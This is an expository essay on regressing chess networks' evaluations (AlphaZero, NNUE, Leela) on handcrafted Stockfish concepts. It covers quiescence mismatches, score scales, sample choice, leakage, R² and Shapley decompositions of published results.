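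A plain piece count gives 0 when material is level, even if a black pawn is attacking White's defended queen. If Black is to move, the quiescence search has Black take the queen to go nine pawns ahead, then White recapture the pawn, which reduces the lead to eight. Black prefers that lead to stopping at 0, so the score is +8 for Black. If White is to move, the queen can move away, and 0 is about right.

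*Quiescence Search*, the documentation for a hobby engine, puts the gain from this extra search at roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, a measure of playing strength.

AlphaZero has no separate quiescence search, so for the position with Black to move, the network itself has to return a value close to +1. A surrogate model that counts level material and a modest bonus for the threat will predict a value near 0. Positions where a queen can be taken are indeed among the worst mismatches between AlphaZero and Stockfish.

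Regressing AlphaZero's value estimate on raw handcrafted terms mixes two tasks, forecasting the immediate captures and judging the position that follows. The network has to do both, but the handcrafted terms only describe the position after the captures are over. An error that comes from missing the captures is weak evidence about whether human ideas of king safety or mobility match the network's.

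The mismatch should be smaller for NNUE, which replaced the handcrafted formula at the ends of the search. Its trainer normally discards positions where the best move is a capture because, as Sobczyk explains, the network handles them poorly and learning from them makes it worse. On a sample full of pending captures, the concepts would therefore explain less of AlphaZero's evaluation than of NNUE's, even if they matched perfectly. Because NNUE has rarely trained on such positions, its output on them is also a dubious target.

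### Comparing like with like

One remedy is to compare the terms and the network only at quiet positions, but it is hard to decide which positions qualify. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a programmer's blog post, requires a quiet position to have no hanging pieces, checks, available captures or immediate threats. This would exclude many ordinary middlegame positions, where some harmless exchange is nearly always possible. The Stockfish trainer uses a quicker test and skips a position if the king is in check or the best move is a capture. In the TalkChess thread *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?*, the chess programmer Ed Schröder suggested also removing positions with hanging pieces, which he thought might raise the share of discarded positions to 50 or 60%.

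Researchers could also keep only the positions where the static score and the quiescence score agree. Pascutto's *stoofvlees data* provides both scores for each position, on a common scale from −1 to 1, so comparing them requires no further search.

Restricting the sample to quiet positions hides the tactical part of the network's evaluation. The share explained may rise because the hard cases are gone, but the higher figure would apply only to the remaining positions. Even a strict filter on captures will leave some calculation in the residual, because a fork or a mating attack can start with a quiet move, and the network's evaluation may reflect it while the handcrafted terms do not.

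The other remedy is to use search on both sides. Researchers could compare the score from a Stockfish search using its handcrafted evaluation with the score from an AlphaZero or Leela search using its network. Both scores would account for the hanging queen, and the comparison would cover sharp positions as well as quiet ones.

Comparing scores after a search would hide where the engines' agreement comes from. If a rook ending is a simple win, both engines will find the win given enough time, even if one evaluates rook endings badly. As the searches get longer, the scores depend more on the correct result of the position and less on the concepts. Some disagreement would also come from the search methods, since Leela averages over many lines and Stockfish reports the score of one. Stockfish's score would also come from a position several moves away, so mobility and king safety on the original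 board would no longer add up to it.

A compromise is to search only captures when computing the handcrafted labels. The researcher finds the quiet position at the end of the best capture sequence, reads the concept labels there and uses them to predict the network's value for the original position. In the example with Black to move, the material label would become +8, and the surrogate model could predict the high value correctly. The labels would still sum to a meaningful score, but they would describe a board the network had not received as input. Reporting this fit next to the ordinary one would show how much of the gap comes from pending captures.

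### Pawn units and winning chances

A target also needs a scale. AlphaZero's value estimate runs from −1 to +1, while Stockfish reports its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, with no such limits. To convert centipawns into winning chances, the chess website Lichess uses a curve based on human games:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368s))

Here s is the score in centipawns, and p is best read as an expected score, with a draw worth half a point. Increasing s from 0 to 150 raises p by 0.13, from 0.50 to 0.63. Increasing s from 900 to 1500 raises p by only 0.03, from 0.965 to 0.996. The second increase is four times as large in centipawns, but it hardly affects the game because the side ahead is already winning easily at 900.

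R² is calculated from squared errors, so the choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two models. In this invented sample, model X gets the lopsided positions exactly right but treats the two close ones as level. Model Y gets the close positions right but underestimates the large leads.

| Position | True score | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1500 | +1500 | +900 |
| B | +150 | 0 | +150 |
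| C | −150 | 0 | −150 |
| D | −1500 | −1500 | −900 |
| **R² in centipawns** | | **0.990** | **0.842** |
| **R² in winning chances** | | **0.931** | **0.996** |

Each of model Y's misses has 16 times the squared error of each of model X's in centipawns, but each of model X's counts about 19 times as much as each of model Y's in winning chances. A researcher who uses centipawns is largely testing whether the concepts can distinguish a big advantage from an enormous one, which a count of material does well. Using winning chances gives more weight to balanced positions and to the subtler concepts that decide them.

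Engine programmers face the same choice in training. According to the TalkChess thread *why is mean-squared-error used as a NNUE loss function*, NNUE training usually compresses the network's output with a curve like the one above, then measures error as the squared difference between expected results. The poster would have preferred Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities and penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

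No single curve suits every engine. In *Sigmoid scale in neural network training question*, Alvin Peng recalled that Stockfish's trainer used to divide scores by 410 before applying σ, and thought that another engine, Koivisto, divided them by 160. A score of 150 becomes 0.59 with the first divisor and 0.72 with the second, compared with 0.63 on the Lichess curve. The value of a centipawn also varies between programs, and according to the University at Buffalo notes, Stockfish used to give strangely high scores to moderate advantages.

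The discrepancy with Leela is even larger. *Q value from Lc0*, by chesskobra, quotes a rough guide by the compiler of a set of openings, in which Leela values between −0.25 and +0.25 correspond to about −30 to +30 centipawns on Stockfish's scale. The Lichess curve converts 30 centipawns to only 0.055 on a scale from −1 to +1. The guide covers only openings, but a small edge is plausibly worth more to a superhuman engine than to the human players behind the Lichess curve. Converting Stockfish's scores with that curve and subtracting them from Leela's values would create large residuals unrelated to concepts.

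It is safer to let the regression find the conversion, which is the purpose of the tanh in McGrath and colleagues' surrogate model. On a scale from −1 to +1, the Lichess curve becomes

2p − 1 = tanh(0.00184s)

so tanh is the same kind of curve with a different range. Inside the tanh, the weighted sum of concept labels acts as a score in pawn units, where a second extra pawn can add as much as the first. The tanh then turns that score into an expected result, where the ninth extra pawn adds very little. The fitted weights set the steepness of the curve, so nobody has to choose a divisor in advance. AlphaZero's value calculation ends in tanh too, as does one of the value formats in Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology*.

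A plain weighted sum would fit poorly at the extremes. If it gave 0.2 for each pawn, it would predict 1.8 for an extra queen, which is worth about nine pawns, but the maximum is 1. A smaller weight would avoid this but underestimate the value of a single pawn in a balanced position.

Applying tanh to the prediction keeps the errors on the network's own scale, where confusing one won position with another adds almost nothing to the total error. Researchers could instead convert the value estimates to pawn units with the inverse of tanh and fit an ordinary weighted sum, but the inverse magnifies tiny differences near the ends of the scale. The step from 0.990 to 0.999 becomes as large as the step from 0 to 0.82, or more than six pawns on the Lichess curve. Differences between won positions would then account for much of the error that the fit tries to reduce.

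## Choosing the positions: why the share explained depends on the sample

R² compares a model's errors with the variance of the target, which depends on the positions the researchers chose. A surrogate model can make errors of the same size in two sets of positions, yet explain most of the variance in one and very little in the other.

### The same error, two values of R²

Suppose a surrogate model predicts value estimates with a mean squared error of 0.04, so a typical miss is about 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1. In a lopsided sample, where one side is often winning, the value estimates have a variance of 0.25:

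R² = 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84

In a sample of balanced positions, the variance is only 0.06:

R² = 1 − 0.04/0.06 = 0.33

If this model uses only material, material looks almost sufficient in the lopsided sample. Suppose that adding mobility and king safety halves the error in both samples, to 0.02. R² then rises from 0.84 to 0.92 in the lopsided sample, which looks like a minor refinement, but from 0.33 to 0.67 in the balanced one, which doubles the share explained.

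In practice, the error would also vary between samples. Value estimates for won positions cluster near +1 or −1, where a model that ends in tanh tends to make only small errors. This would probably widen the gap between the two figures.

The same problem arises in medicine. *Machine Learning Techniques for Developing Remotely Monitored Central Nervous System Biomarkers*, a review of wearable sensors, warns that R² is not always comparable across datasets because groups of patients differ in how much their measurements vary.

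Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how well the labels help to choose moves, instead of the share they explain. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) describes a linear model with ten yes-or-no board patterns as its labels, fitted to Stockfish's scores for 200,000 winning and losing positions. In that sample, any label related to material would explain an inflated share of the scores. However, the test compared pairs of continuations from the same starting position and counted how often the model scored the one beginning with Stockfish's best move above the one beginning with a worse move. The spread of advantages across the sample affects this figure much less, but a model could rank moves correctly while getting the size of every advantage wrong.

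### Where the positions come from

Human tournament games contain well-known openings, ordinary mistakes and many positions where one side has a clear advantage. Resignations reduce the number of hopeless positions.

The balance of a self-play sample depends on how the games start and stop. Two copies of a strong engine may stay nearly equal for a long time, so developers try to add variety. Christopher Whittington wrote in the TalkChess thread *Games for Training NNUE?* that developers generally start games from large collections of openings or after a series of random moves, and sometimes add Chess960 positions. AlphaZero's training program picked the first thirty moves of each game partly at random, counting each side's moves separately. It ended 80% of games early, once the expected score for one side fell to 5% or less, and played out the other 20%. Early stopping removes many easily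 won endings, where material alone would predict the value well. Pascutto keeps games played to the end in separate files, so this effect could be measured.

Games between different engines can be much less balanced. Leela Chess Zero's *A Standard Dataset* (2018) describes 2.5 million games from CCRL, a project that ranks chess engines by playing them against each other. In the test set, White won 38% of the games, Black won 30% and 32% were drawn. Many games were probably decisive because the engines differed in strength.

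Puzzles usually have one move that is far better than the rest, often because it wins material or forces mate. The value estimates should therefore vary widely across puzzles, but labels computed before the winning move may not show why one side is winning, so R² could still be low.

Collections that illustrate strategic ideas are biased in a different way, because textbook examples are much more common in them than in ordinary play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts chose and labelled for ideas such as knight outposts and open files. Such positions are useful for testing whether a network recognises a concept, but they would be a poor basis for estimating how much of its evaluation the concept explains in ordinary play.

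Random positions, made by scattering pieces over the board or playing random legal moves, would contain huge differences in material and many pieces that could be captured immediately. The differences in material might raise R², while the available captures might lower it. Either way, the result would have little bearing on real games, since evaluating such boards well would do little to improve the play of Stockfish or a fully trained AlphaZero.

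Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are useless. Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts, and found that probes recognised the concepts less accurately there than in standard chess. The network they studied plays standard chess at grandmaster level but Chess960 at closer to amateur level. If a surrogate model explained less of the network's evaluation on Chess960 positions, that might be because the network's forecasts were worse there.

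### The two main samples

McGrath and colleagues randomly selected 100,000 games from the full ChessBase archive, a large commercial collection, and computed labels for every position. After removing duplicates, they drew 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. For probes of yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the sample so that half the positions contained the concept. Some concepts were so rare that this reduced the training set to about 50,000 positions.

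Removing duplicates changes the mix of positions. The starting position occurs in nearly all of the 100,000 games but only once in the final pool, and common opening positions also lose most of their copies. Most of these positions are nearly level, so removing the copies probably increases both the variance of the value estimates and R². The researchers identified duplicates by their FEN strings, a standard text notation for positions. A full FEN string includes the move number, so the same arrangement of pieces at move 12 and at move 14 would count as two positions unless the researchers dropped the move number.

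Pálsson and Björnsson randomly sampled 100,000 positions from a Leela-generated dataset that the developers of Stockfish's trainer listed as a good source of training data. Some of those positions may have been in the network's training data, because in June 2021 Stockfish adopted a network trained on Leela's data (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021).

Such an overlap wouldn't reveal the surrogate model's targets, because the surrogate is trained to predict the network's output, not the score the network learned from. But the network may evaluate positions it was trained on more accurately than new ones, so the results might not hold for positions unlike its training data.

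The two studies used different samples as well as different labels, so their shares aren't directly comparable. A difference between the samples in the spread of values could by itself produce a gap between the shares.

### Whether human games favour human concepts

McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of positions from human games so that they could compare versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. Weak and strong players reach very different positions, so if each version had supplied its own games, a change in the results could have come from the positions instead of the network.

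However, a fixed set of positions from games played by the final version of AlphaZero would also have given every version the same test. Human players tend to choose positions they understand, where familiar principles work well, so a sample of their games may contain too few positions where those principles fail.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this point in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They passed 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they varied, and treated it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

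| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games produced about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, and 3% more in layer 23, which belongs to the move probabilities. The inputs were about equally varied, so more varied boards probably don't explain the difference. This suggests that human games miss something, but not much. The difference almost disappears in layers 20 and 21, whose small sizes suggest that they belong to the value calculation. Rank also counts every direction equally, however much or little it affects the evaluation, so these figures can't show how much R² would change.

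For a comparison in a later experiment, Schut and colleagues took ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, reasoning that those games were of higher quality and closer to the network's training data. A network may make worse forecasts for positions it would rarely reach itself, and human games contain many such positions.

The most direct test would be to fit the same surrogate model to positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games, chosen so that the value estimates have the same distribution in both samples. If the concepts still explained more in the human games, the difference in spread could not be the reason. Neither McGrath and colleagues nor Pálsson and Björnsson made this comparison.

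### Positions from the same game

Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single move, so the pawns and kings are often in the same places and the value estimate may hardly change. If one position is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a flexible model can do well by fitting details of that game. This is called leakage, and it makes the share explained look higher than it would be for new games.

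When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero, they used at most about 30 positions per game on average, because successive positions are strongly correlated and using all of them could lead to overfitting. For the concept experiments, though, they pooled the positions from all the games before dividing them into training and test sets, so positions from one game could end up in both.

The effect was probably small. If an average game has 80 positions, 100,000 games supply about 8 million, and the training set contains one in 80 of them. About 63% of test positions would then share a game with at least one training position, but only about 5% would have a training position within two moves, counting each side's moves separately. A surrogate model with six weights also cannot memorise individual games. The risk is greater for probes, which use thousands of activations, and for flexible surrogate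 models such as neural networks.

Pálsson and Björnsson tested their probes by cross-validation, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set. They don't mention keeping positions from the same game in the same fifth, so some games may have been split between the training and test data. The extent of any leakage would depend on how many games their 100,000 positions came from.

Dividing the games into training and test sets before drawing any positions solves this problem. *chessmodel data*, a collection of games for training chess networks, is split by game into 90% for training and 10% for validation, after games with identical move sequences are removed. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021), Stockfish's developers used a whole file of Leela data for validation in a 2021 training run. This probably kept most games from being split between the training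 and validation sets.

Splitting by game doesn't remove positions that occur in several games. The CCRL dataset has separate training and test games, but only about 86% of the test positions are unique, even when positions with different preceding moves count as different. Researchers should therefore split by game, then remove any test position that also appears in the training set.

### Leaving out positions with equal material

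McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much AlphaZero values each type of piece, using a surrogate model whose only inputs were the differences between White's and Black's numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They fitted it only to positions where at least one of those differences was not zero.

This was reasonable for estimating piece values. When all five differences are zero, the model predicts the same value whatever its piece weights are, so these positions can't help determine the weights. But the selection would inflate the share explained. Suppose half the positions in a sample have unequal material and half have equal material. The values have a variance of 0.25 in the first half and 0.04 in the second. In both halves, the average value is zero and the model's mean squared error is 0.04. R² is 0.84 for the positions with unequal material and 0 for the others.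 For the whole sample, the variance is 0.145 and R² is 1 − 0.04/0.145, or about 0.72.

The 0.84 leaves out all the positions where piece counts explain nothing, so it should not be quoted as the share of the network's evaluation that piece counts explain. Other filters can have a similar effect, including those that select quiet positions, such as the algorithm that *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) proposes.

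### What to report alongside R²

*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends reading R² together with the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, because R² doesn't directly show how large the errors are. For chess, reporting the variance of the target would also help. From an R² of 0.84 and a variance of 0.25, for example, readers can work out that the typical error is about 0.2 and judge whether that is small enough for their purposes.

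Results should also be broken down by game phase. Pálsson and Björnsson did this for their piece values and probes, using eight groups based on the number of pieces on the board. They found, for example, that probes recovered the passed-pawns and winnable terms more accurately as the number of pieces fell. The share explained by a surrogate model could vary just as much, and a sample with many endgames would then give a different overall figure from one with many middlegames.

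Breaking the results down by size of advantage needs more care, because grouping positions by their value estimates removes most of the variance within each group. If a group's estimates all lie between −0.1 and +0.1, their variance can't exceed 0.01, so a model with a mean squared error of 0.04 on that group would have an R² of −3 or lower. The average error is more informative for such narrow groups. Researchers could also group positions by material difference, which leaves more variation in the value estimates.

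The confidence interval for the share explained should reflect the number of games. McGrath and colleagues calculated intervals for their concept weights from three AlphaZero training runs, with three samples for each. Those intervals measure how much the weights vary between networks and samples, but they aren't intervals for the share explained on new games.

To get one, researchers can draw games at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with. They then calculate R² on all the positions from those games, repeat the process a thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This can make a large difference when each game supplies many positions. For an average error, the effective number of independent positions is roughly

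n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of positions, m is the number from each game and r is the correlation between errors in the same game. With 10,000 positions, ten from each of 1,000 games, and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth only about 1,800 independent positions, and the correct interval is more than twice as wide as one that ignores the games. In McGrath and colleagues' test set, which has about one position for every three games, the correction would be very small.

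## Fitting a linear model: the shares reported so far

Researchers have published several linear surrogate models of chess networks but have reported the share explained for only one. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson report that thirteen handcrafted terms explain slightly less than half of the variance in NNUE's evaluation, although other numbers in the same paper imply about three-quarters. McGrath and colleagues published the weights of their models of AlphaZero's value estimate, but they do not report the share explained in the 2021 preprint or in the main text of the 2022 article.

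| Target | Concept labels | Model | Error minimised | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value estimate | 5 differences in piece counts | tanh of a weighted sum | absolute | not given |
| AlphaZero's value estimate | 6 terms from Stockfish 8 | tanh of a weighted sum | absolute | not given |
| NNUE's evaluation | 5 differences in piece counts | weighted sum | squared | not given |
| NNUE's evaluation | 13 terms from Stockfish 14.1 | weighted sum | squared | 0.497 |
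| NNUE's evaluation | 23 mixed labels | weighted sum | squared | not given |
| Stockfish 14.1's handcrafted evaluation | the same 13 terms | weighted sum | squared | 0.999 |

### The AlphaZero regression

To fit their formula, tanh(w·c + b), where w·c is shorthand for the weighted sum of the concept labels, McGrath and colleagues chose the weights w and the constant b that minimise the average absolute difference from the value estimate v over N = 100,000 training positions:

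(1/N) × Σ |tanh(w·c + b) − v|

They repeated the fit on the same chess positions for many saved versions of the network from a training run of a million steps. Each step adjusts the network using 4,096 positions.

Their first model, for piece values, used only the five differences in piece counts as labels. Their second used six of Stockfish 8's twelve terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. It left out pawn structure, passed pawns and the terms for the placement of knights, bishops, rooks and queens.

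The researchers divided each of the six terms by its standard deviation, which makes the weights easier to compare. Suppose material has a standard deviation of 400 units and mobility has one of 40. If both had a weight of 0.002 per unit, a typical difference in material would change the prediction ten times as much as a typical difference in mobility. After the division, the weights are 0.8 and 0.08, which reflect that tenfold difference. The division doesn't change the predictions or the share explained.

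### Why they minimised the absolute error

McGrath and colleagues found that minimising squared errors, as most regressions do, systematically underestimated the weights of the pieces. They don't explain why, but pending captures are a plausible cause.

In a made-up example, the side to move is a queen down in ten positions. The value estimate is −0.9 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, where that side can take the opponent's queen at once. The single prediction that minimises total absolute error is the median, −0.9, while the mean, −0.81, minimises total squared error. Undoing the tanh turns these into −1.47 and −1.13, so the one unusual position would make the queen's weight 23% smaller if the fit minimised squared error instead of absolute error.

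The choice also affects R², which uses squared errors. In the example, predicting −0.9 gives a total squared error of 0.81, while predicting −0.81 gives about 0.73. An R² calculated from the AlphaZero models would therefore probably be a little lower than the highest possible with the same formula and labels.

Pálsson and Björnsson fitted linear models to Stockfish's two evaluations using both kinds of error. Squared error again gave slightly lower piece values, but both methods gave values close to the textbook ones, and the comparison between the two evaluations had the same result. They kept squared error for their main results.

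### How the weights changed during training

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that material began to influence the value estimate at about 16,000 steps, and that king safety, threats and mobility did so from 32,000 steps. Space received a fairly low weight late in training, and imbalance received a small negative one. In the model based on piece counts, the pieces' relative values settled near the usual ones after 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through the run.

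For the journal article, McGrath and colleagues used three training runs to test when each weight first differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space did so at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and didn't grow substantially until 32,000. Imbalance gained a minimal weight at 32,000 steps, but that weight soon returned to about zero.

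The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a weight can be measurably different from zero long before it is large enough to matter. Space is the hardest to reconcile, since it appears late in one account and among the first in the other. Perhaps its weight was tiny but consistent from early on. Imbalance may have added little beyond material because both depend on the same piece counts.

Kramnik described a similar order of learning after looking at games between different versions of AlphaZero. He assessed 100 games from each pairing before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 training steps handled material crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps, which handled it well. The main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety, and by 128,000 the network was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This isn't an independent check of the regression,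 because Kramnik was a co-author and games depend on move selection as well as evaluation. But his account makes it less likely that the order is an artefact of Stockfish's labels.

The order is more informative than the exact step counts. The network discovered standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, but McGrath and colleagues point out that this timing depends on the training settings. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaced the network that played the training games, and a different interval would have shifted the step counts.

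### Why the weights don't give the share explained

A label's weight measures how steeply the prediction rises with that label, while R² measures how closely the value estimates follow the prediction. Suppose an early version of a network computes exactly tanh(0.1m), where m is the standardised material label. A later version computes tanh(0.8m) and then adjusts the result for patterns that have no labels. The weight on material has grown eightfold, but the share that material explains has fallen below 100%.

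The weights may therefore grow during training partly because the network's evaluations move further from zero. A network that rates nearly every position close to zero can only produce small weights, and the weights will rise as its evaluations spread out, even if the concepts explain no more of the variation. The journal article's piece values avoid this problem because each is divided by the weight of a pawn, but they don't show the share explained either.

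McGrath and colleagues call Stockfish's material term "strongly indicative" of AlphaZero's assessment. That is probably right for positions with a large difference in material, but the weights can't show how much of the variance in AlphaZero's assessment the term explains. The preprint's R² above 0.75 doesn't measure this either, because it comes from a probe that works in the opposite direction, predicting Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations.

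Outside researchers can't fill the gap without AlphaZero's weights, and McGrath and colleagues write in the journal article that sharing these would be "technically infeasible at present". Even if they published an R² for their six-term model, it would cover only half of Stockfish 8's terms. The omitted terms include passed pawns, which contributed noticeably in the NNUE regression.

### The NNUE regression

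Pálsson and Björnsson calculated the thirteen handcrafted terms for their 100,000 positions, along with the static scores from Stockfish 14.1's handcrafted evaluation and its NNUE. They fitted a weighted sum of the terms to each score by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared errors. They report that the terms explain less than 50% of the variation in NNUE's score and conclude that the two evaluations disagree considerably. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, gives the exact R² as 0.497 for NNUE and 0.999 for the handcrafted evaluation.

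An R² of 0.497 means the correlation between the predictions and NNUE's scores is about 0.70 (√0.497). The typical error is about 0.71 (√0.503) times the standard deviation of the scores. Knowing all thirteen terms therefore reduces the typical error by only 29% compared with predicting the average score every time.

The handcrafted score, however it is rescaled, can't explain much more than 49.7% of the variance in NNUE's scores on these positions. It is almost exactly the sum of the thirteen terms, and the least-squares fit is already the weighted sum of those terms that explains the most variance.

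Pálsson and Björnsson don't mention using separate test positions for this regression. That hardly matters, because a model with thirteen weights and a constant can barely overfit 100,000 positions. R² on new positions from the same source should be only about 0.0001 lower.

Other choices could have had a larger effect. One of the thirteen terms, winnable, depends on the sum of the others, so the other twelve alone would explain at most 49.7%. The model also has no tanh, and the researchers don't mention converting the scores into winning chances. A few positions with enormous advantages may therefore have influenced the result more than many balanced ones, and R² could be higher or lower on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1.

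In the same study, Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a model with only the five differences in piece counts. NNUE's piece values were close to the textbook ones, though slightly lower, while the handcrafted evaluation's were slightly higher, especially for the queen. In both evaluations, the other pieces lost value relative to pawns as the board emptied. Although the two evaluations value the pieces similarly, the handcrafted terms leave much of NNUE's score unexplained. AlphaZero's textbook piece values therefore don't rule out a large unexplained share in its evaluation either.

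Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted a linear model that predicts NNUE's score from 23 labels: the five differences in piece counts, five Stockfish terms and thirteen yes-or-no labels, such as whether White has connected rooks. With the other labels held constant, NNUE gave a side a better score if it had the bishop pair, connected rooks, control of an open file or an opponent with doubled pawns. They report only this model's weights, not the share it explains, which would have been easier to interpret because the model leaves out winnable.

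### Two totals that should be equal

Pálsson and Björnsson also calculated a Shapley share of R² for each of the thirteen terms. These shares should add up to the R² of the full model. Suppose material alone explains 0.40 of the variance, mobility alone explains 0.20, and the two together explain 0.50. If material is added to the model first, it contributes 0.40 and mobility contributes 0.10. If mobility is added first, it contributes 0.20 and material contributes 0.30. The Shapley shares are the averages over the two orders, 0.35 for material and 0.15 for mobility. They add up to 0.50 because the contributions add up to 0.50 in each order.

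The published shares for the handcrafted evaluation add up to 1.000, which agrees with its R² of 0.999. The shares for NNUE add up to 0.749, but its R² is 0.497.

Rounding can't explain the difference of 0.252. The paper gives each share to three decimal places, so thirteen rounding errors could change the total by at most 0.0065. Sampling error can't explain it either. Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the shares from randomly chosen orders instead of all possible orders, which makes the individual shares less certain. But the contributions in each order add up to the R² of the full model, so the total should be correct however few orders they used.

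The starting point of the calculation could matter. In the thesis, Pálsson describes a general version of the method that starts from a baseline, for example with every input set to zero, and adds one input at a time. Suppose the researchers applied this to a model they had already fitted, without refitting it for each set of terms. With every term at zero, the model would predict only its constant b. If b differed from the average score, R² would start below zero:

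starting R² = −(average score − b)² ÷ variance of the scores

The shares would then add up to the final R² minus the negative starting R². For the shares to total 0.749 with a final R² of 0.497, the starting R² would have to be −0.252, putting b half a standard deviation from NNUE's average score. For the handcrafted evaluation, the same calculation puts the distance below a tenth of a standard deviation. Both could be true only if the average values of the terms nearly cancelled out in one model but not in the other, which seems unlikely for two models of the same positions.

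The two results may also come from different sets of positions, or from scores on different scales. The unexplained part is almost exactly twice as large in the regression (0.503) as in the Shapley calculation (0.251). Two samples would produce that pattern if the model's errors were equally large in both but the scores in the regression's sample had half the variance. The factor of two may also be a coincidence, since Pálsson and Björnsson describe only one sample and don't mention rescaling the scores.

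It is unclear from the published numbers whether the terms explain about half of NNUE's evaluation or about three-quarters. Pálsson's thesis, in its summary of the paper, repeats the table of Shapley shares and also says the terms explain about 50%, without commenting on the conflict. The better figure to quote is 0.497, because the researchers state it directly and base their conclusion on it. Rerunning the regression would be the best way to settle the question, and the thesis names a public repository for the code.

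### What the NNUE figure says about AlphaZero and Leela

The NNUE result is an uncertain substitute for the missing AlphaZero result, because the two cases differ in several ways that could raise or lower the share explained. They are similar in that both networks evaluate chess positions far better than the old formula, and the labels come from two versions of the same program.

Some of them suggest that the handcrafted terms should explain less of AlphaZero's value estimate, which has to account for pending captures and also draws on earlier positions. NNUE's design probably also helps a linear model, because part of its output is a plain sum of learned values for pieces on particular squares, much like the handcrafted material term. Pálsson and Björnsson describe this part as going to the output after a single linear layer. AlphaZero has no such direct sum, and its value estimate comes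 out of 20 blocks of computation, which leave much more room for combinations that a weighted sum can't express.

However, NNUE's eight small sub-networks make a linear fit harder. The network chooses between them by the number of pieces on the board, so a single set of linear weights has to average over all eight. The handcrafted terms also adjust for the phase of the game, but Stockfish's programmers chose those adjustments, and they may not match what the sub-networks learned.

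AlphaZero's scale could also raise the share of its evaluation that the concepts explain, because it compresses the large advantages that may have dominated the squared errors in the NNUE regression. McGrath and colleagues' sample of human games may also have contained many decisive positions, which would raise the share explained even by a model based mainly on material.

The training also differs. The NNUE in Stockfish 14.1 probably learned mostly from Leela's search scores, so the result is slightly more relevant to Leela than to AlphaZero, and some of what the handcrafted terms miss in NNUE may have come from Leela. But NNUE is much smaller than Leela's network and can't reproduce everything in those scores. The part of its evaluation that the terms don't explain may also include errors that Leela doesn't make.

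The NNUE figure therefore can't be used to estimate or bound the share for AlphaZero or Leela. It does show that a weighted sum of all the handcrafted terms can leave a quarter to a half of a strong network's evaluation unexplained, even when the network does the same job as the formula it replaced. Anyone who claims that six of those terms capture nearly all of AlphaZero's evaluation would need to measure how much they capture.

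### No direct figure for Leela

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a regression of Leela's value estimate on human-labelled concepts that reports the share explained. The nearest work uses probes: *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* describes repeating McGrath and colleagues' concept detection on large open-source chess models, with results similar to those for AlphaZero. The accompanying code, patrik-ha's *II-map*, downloads Leela's weights for this purpose. The paper's results support the view that Leela and AlphaZero encode similar concepts, but they don't show how much of Leela's value estimate those concepts explain. The 2026 linear model of discovered board patterns doesn't show this either, since it was fitted to Stockfish's score.

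The measurement would be fairly easy. Leela's weights are public, and so is the old Stockfish code that produces the labels. A study as large as the AlphaZero one would need only 130,000 passes through the network, one for each position. Researchers could also run NNUE on the same positions, convert both outputs to expected results and fit the same model to each. Any difference in R² would then come from the networks rather than from the differences in labels, samples and scales that make existing studies hard to compare.

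## Dividing the credit among overlapping concepts

R² measures how much of the network's evaluation a whole set of concept labels explains. Even when R² is known precisely, there may be no single way to divide it among material, mobility and king safety, because chess concepts are correlated, which statisticians call collinearity. For example, a side that wins a rook also gains the rook's moves and threats, so the labels for material, mobility and threats tend to rise together. If the labels were uncorrelated, R² would be the sum of what each label explains alone, as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) notes.

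### Two concepts that overlap

In an invented sample, the labels for material and mobility have a correlation of 0.8. Material has a correlation of 0.7 with the network's value estimate, and mobility has one of 0.6. All three are standardised, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The least-squares weights are then

material: (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.61

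mobility: (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.11

and R² is 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.11 × 0.6, or 0.494 before rounding the weights.

Mobility alone explains 0.36 of the variance (0.6²), and adding material raises this by 0.134. Material alone explains 0.49, and adding mobility raises this by only 0.004. Mobility's contribution is therefore either 0.36 or 0.004, depending on which label is added first. *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls this a "first come first serve" system.

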